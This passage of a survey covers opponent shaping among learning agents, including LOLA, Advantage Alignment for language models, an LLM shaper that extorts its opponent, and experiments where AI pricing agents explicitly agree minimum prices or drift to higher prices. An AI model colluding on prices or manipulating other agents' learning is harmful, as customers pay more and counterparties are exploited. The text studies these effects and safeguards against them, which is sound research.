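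Letcher and colleagues built a game to show this problem, in which two riders on a tandem face opposite ways. If they push by $x$ and $y$, their payoffs are $-(x+y)^2+2x$ and $-(x+y)^2+2y$. Each does better by pushing forwards, but their pushes must roughly cancel out for them to move together. Ordinary learners settle where $x+y=1$ and average a payoff of 0. Two LOLA learners each push harder because they expect the other to ease off. At a learning rate of 0.1, they end at $x+y=1.33$ and average about $-0.44$.

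#### Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher and colleagues correct this with a method called Stable Opponent Shaping. It builds on LookAhead, an older rule in which an agent anticipates its rival's next step but does not try to influence it. LookAhead preserves the game's fixed points. Stable Opponent Shaping adds LOLA's shaping term, multiplied by a number $p$ between 0 and 1 that it recalculates at each update. If the shaping term opposes the LookAhead step, the method reduces $p$ until the combined step points in broadly the same direction as LookAhead's. It also shrinks $p$ towards zero near a fixed point.

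The method provably converges to stable fixed points if it starts near them and the learning rate is small enough. In experiments, it matched LOLA in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and reached an average loss of 0 in the tandem game.

The guarantee is valuable only if the fixed points are good. In the effort example, effort 2 is a stable fixed point, so Stable Opponent Shaping preserves it. Two such learners that start with no effort return to 2 and get $-4$ each, whereas LOLA learners would stay at zero. This is less of a problem in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma because tit-for-tat is another fixed point there, and shaping can steer the agents to it before they come near mutual defection. An operator should therefore find out where the fixed points are before choosing a method that preserves them.

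### Advantage Alignment and language models

A cheaper form of shaping came from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. The advantage of an action is the amount by which it beats what the agent expected to earn in that state. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at time $t$ with

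$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. The sum records how well the interaction has gone for agent 1 lately, and $A^2_t$ is how well agent 2 is doing now.

Suppose an action loses agent 1 half a point ($A^1_t=-0.5$) and gains agent 2 three points, with $\beta\gamma=0.1$. If agent 1's recent sum is 2, the total is $-0.5+0.6=0.1$, so agent 1 learns to do the favour more often. If the recent sum is $-2$, the total is $-1.1$ and it learns to withhold the favour. Agent 1 therefore learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment, and agents trained with this rule in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma play something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA does much the same thing implicitly. They also prove that the added term is zero at any Nash equilibrium,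 so it does not move two agents that already defect every time towards cooperation.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, adapted the method to language models. They first trained several open-weight models with ordinary reinforcement learning in three two-player games: a disguised iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing items, one with conversation and one without. The models started out fairly cooperative, but this training made all of them greedy. The greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model not trained for these games, which cooperated too readily when set to low reasoning effort.

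Models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and stopped cooperating with greedy players. They remained robust even when their weights were frozen and an opponent kept learning to beat them. Piche and colleagues sometimes matched the models against saved earlier versions during training so that they wouldn't adapt only to the latest versions.

The main practical obstacle is that training requires the other agent's advantages, and so its rewards, although the finished model does not. A company that trains all the agents on its own server can supply this information, but two competitors probably will not share it. The games also had only two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated economy of five companies and three investors exposed to climate risk. Agents trained with Advantage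 Alignment ended with more total wealth than agents trained with standard methods. However, creating a real conflict between private and collective interest required making spending on climate mitigation 70 times as effective as in the original simulation.

### Does shaping start its own race?

If looking one step ahead gives an agent an advantage, its rival has a reason to look two steps ahead. Foerster and colleagues tested this in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that switches from ordinary learning to LOLA does better whether its rival uses ordinary learning or LOLA. But if the rival uses LOLA, an agent that models it as a LOLA learner gets a reward of $-1.17$, instead of the $-1.04$ it would get with plain LOLA. This extra modelling lowers both agents' rewards, so neither has a reason to look further ahead.

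Agents could also race to use ever larger look-ahead steps. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2021) gave different step sizes to agents that can predict each other's responses. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation yields 30, an agent with a step of 3 received 29.4 and its opponent, with a step of 1, received 29.6, so the larger step brought no advantage. When both agents used a step of 30, their payoff fell to about 24.

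The result was different in Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each can swerve or go straight. Each gets 30 if both swerve and $-30$ if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. The table shows the average payoff to the agent in the row when both use LOLA.

| Look-ahead step | Rival uses 1 | Rival uses 3 | Rival uses 10 | Rival uses 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
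| **1** | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| **3** | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| **10** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| **30** | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

If both agents start with a step of 1, either owner gains by raising it to 3. The other owner then does the same, and both are back to about 21. Neither gains by going to 10, because an agent with that step gets almost nothing against a rival with a step of 3. The race is therefore short and leaves the owners no better off. Hutter tried only four step sizes, so the stopping point is approximate.

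Under the simplified formulas that Foerster and Letcher's teams originally used, large steps can lead both drivers to go straight, because each learns as if the other were about to swerve. In the tandem game, a LOLA learner exploits a Stable Opponent Shaping learner. The choice of algorithm is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each owner does better with LOLA whatever the other chooses, but both do better if both choose Stable Opponent Shaping than if both choose LOLA. Neither owner can solve this alone, but a shared rule about permitted algorithms could.

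### One-sided shaping and extortion

Shaping can help the agent that does not use it. In the effort example, when a LOLA agent is paired with an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent falls to zero effort and the ordinary learner settles at 1. The LOLA agent's payoff rises from $-4$ to $-3$, while the ordinary learner's rises from $-4$ to 0.5. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the LOLA agent does better than the ordinary learner, $-1.28$ against $-1.54$, but both do better than the $-1.99$ that two ordinary learners get.

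A shaper rewarded over a longer period can be much harsher. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models (gemma-2-2b) on repeated games. The ordinary learner updated after every 20-round episode. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes, so its reward reflected how its play affected several of its opponent's updates. It didn't need access to the opponent's weights.

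Two ordinary learners in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma ended in mutual defection, earning 1 a round each. When a shaper replaced one of them, it earned 3.96 a round and its opponent earned 0.10. The shaper cooperated at first, sharply reduced its cooperation, held it at that level long enough to keep its opponent cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest. This goes beyond the extortion that game theorists had described for fixed strategies, against which an opponent can always protect itself by defecting. Constant defection would have earned the shaper's opponent at least 1 a round here too, but its own learning led it to do worse.

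This suggests a simple safeguard. The operator can calculate the average reward an agent could guarantee itself whatever others do, and switch the agent to the policy that guarantees it if its actual average stays lower. This rule would have caught the shaper in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Matching Pennies, where the victim averaged $-0.99$ but could have guaranteed an average of 0 by choosing heads or tails with equal probability. It would not have helped in Chicken, where the shaper earned 2.98 and its opponent 1.01, about what the opponent could guarantee itself by swerving. Freezing an agent's weights while it deals with unfamiliar agents also blocks this kind of shaping, since there are no updates to steer, but it also prevents the agent from adapting to changes that aren't manipulative.

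A shaper's effect on its neighbours depends on what its owner rewards it for, and the same method can make cooperation more likely. In Stag Hunt, nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on the safe option with the lower reward, and the average reward was 1.30. With a shaper, all pairs coordinated on the better option and received about 3.96 each.

### Rules outside the learners

Changes to a learning rule cannot help an operator whose agents run on fixed weights or who does not control the other side's training. The remaining remedies are rules about what each agent may do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, sorts these rules by who can impose them. A single organisation that governs every agent can set any rule, while organisations that share a platform have to agree on rules. On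 the open internet, no one has authority over all the agents. Piche and colleagues mention an open-internet case in which AI companies' crawlers took down small code-hosting sites while competing to download training data. A site can block crawlers or limit their requests, but it cannot make them take turns.

If each file or disk has one owner, agents have fewer resources to compete for. Something like this arose unprompted when Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents twelve hours to build a computer game together. Agents based on two older models worked on the same files and got in each other's way. In groups of 80, agents based on one of these models proposed 876 changes and those based on the other proposed 980, and few were completed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files, so they barely worked together.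 Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed their changes. Because this compares models rather than rules, it doesn't show how much an ownership rule would help a given model. Anthropic also varied the instructions, but assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

A rate limit of one request a minute, instead of 30 a second, would have cut the traffic in Anthropic's job-queue experiment to about 1,300 requests, which is still eleven for every job the system accepted. Anthropic did not test this lower limit. An agent might respond by opening more accounts, so the limit should apply to each owner rather than each account.

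**Communication.** Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on how to share the queue, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to collaborate. Anthropic has also tried a forum in a search for software flaws, where 45 Mythos Preview agents with a forum found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The agents with the forum also generated about four times as much text and searched more of the code. Within the same directories, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. The forum let the agents specialise, but the experiment did not measure whether it reduced conflict.

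**Referral to a human.** When two owners have given incompatible orders, no learning rule can satisfy both. Claude agents in the migration experiment often asked for a person to step in, but Anthropic does not report any reply, so the experiment does not show how well referral works. A workable rule would have each agent stop, leave the other's work intact and send both orders to someone with authority over both owners. It also needs a default for when nobody replies, such as leaving the original program running. The main drawback is delay, which grows if agents also refer trivial clashes.

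### When settled agents harm outsiders

So far, cooperation between the agents has counted as success. Between competing sellers, though, cooperation can mean high prices. A low price is then like a heavy load, because it benefits each seller individually but lowers both sellers' profits when both do it. Customers benefit from this conflict. If the sellers stop undercutting each other, they will pass every stability test while their customers pay higher prices.

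Anthropic put three to eight agents into a pricing game in which all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone is weaker evidence, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price in a fully competitive market. Whether it shows collusion depends on how far the shared price is above cost.

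Agents can also reach high prices without any agreement or threat. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment from September 2026 that tested whether prices depend on how agents are paired. The experiment used a standard simulated market with two sellers, in which earlier researchers had found that Q-learners charge more than the competitive price. Each of the four agents set its price with a Q-table. In half of the runs, each agent kept the same competitor throughout, and in the other half the experimenters reshuffled the pairs after every episode. They also varied whether agents could see their rival's prices and whether they could send messages.

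Keeping the same partner instead of reshuffling partners raised profits by 0.27 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35) on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. The effect was positive in all 20 pairs of runs and just as strong when the rival's prices were hidden. In the hidden-price runs, the average price was 1.66 with a permanent partner and 1.58 with reshuffling, so customers paid about 5 per cent more when partners were permanent. By the end of training, the profit gap was 0.52 with hidden prices and 0.15 with visible prices, though the gap with visible prices could have been zero.

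The usual explanation for collusion, that agents punish price cuts, fails here because these agents cannot see price cuts. Arslan and colleagues favour the explanation that the two learners' estimates become coupled. When one agent tries a high price, its rival sells more at that moment and raises its estimate for whatever price it was charging. If the same two agents keep meeting, their estimates drift upwards together. Only about half of the predictions from this explanation were in the right direction, so it remains a candidate. A simpler control supports the idea that keeping the same partner matters. With only two agents, reshuffling always returned the same partner, and the effect of reshuffling disappeared.

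The effect also appeared in some language models that the researchers prompted but did not train. When the prompt left out the rival's price, permanent pairing raised profits by 0.38 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and by 0.55 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Two models from other families showed no effect. One of them, Mistral-7B, charged close to the monopoly price with or without a permanent partner.

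These results affect how a regulator should look for the problem. A common test is to force one seller to cut its price and watch for retaliation, but this would find nothing where prices are hidden. In that case, it works better to check whether a seller could profit by deviating, as exploitability measures do. From 80 per cent of the starting points, agents with permanent partners and hidden prices would have profited immediately from a price cut, and the cut would have gone unanswered. Checking for profitable deviations can miss the problem when sellers have learned to punish price cuts effectively, because a cut is then unprofitable and the high price looks like an ordinary equilibrium. The regulator therefore also has to compare the price with cost.

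Reshuffling could help where a platform decides which sellers compete with each other. In a simpler version of the experiment, a one-in-four chance of re-pairing agents after each episode lowered profits as much as re-pairing them every time. Arslan and colleagues do not claim that reshuffling would work or be free of cost in a real market, and it cannot help where geography determines which sellers compete.

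It also works against opponent shaping and tit-for-tat, which depend on the same agents meeting repeatedly. The operator of a shared server, where mutual restraint helps nearly everyone, therefore has reason to keep the same agents together, but a marketplace operator has reason to separate them. The marketplace operator may even want to withhold the kind of communication channel that would help agents on a server share a job queue.
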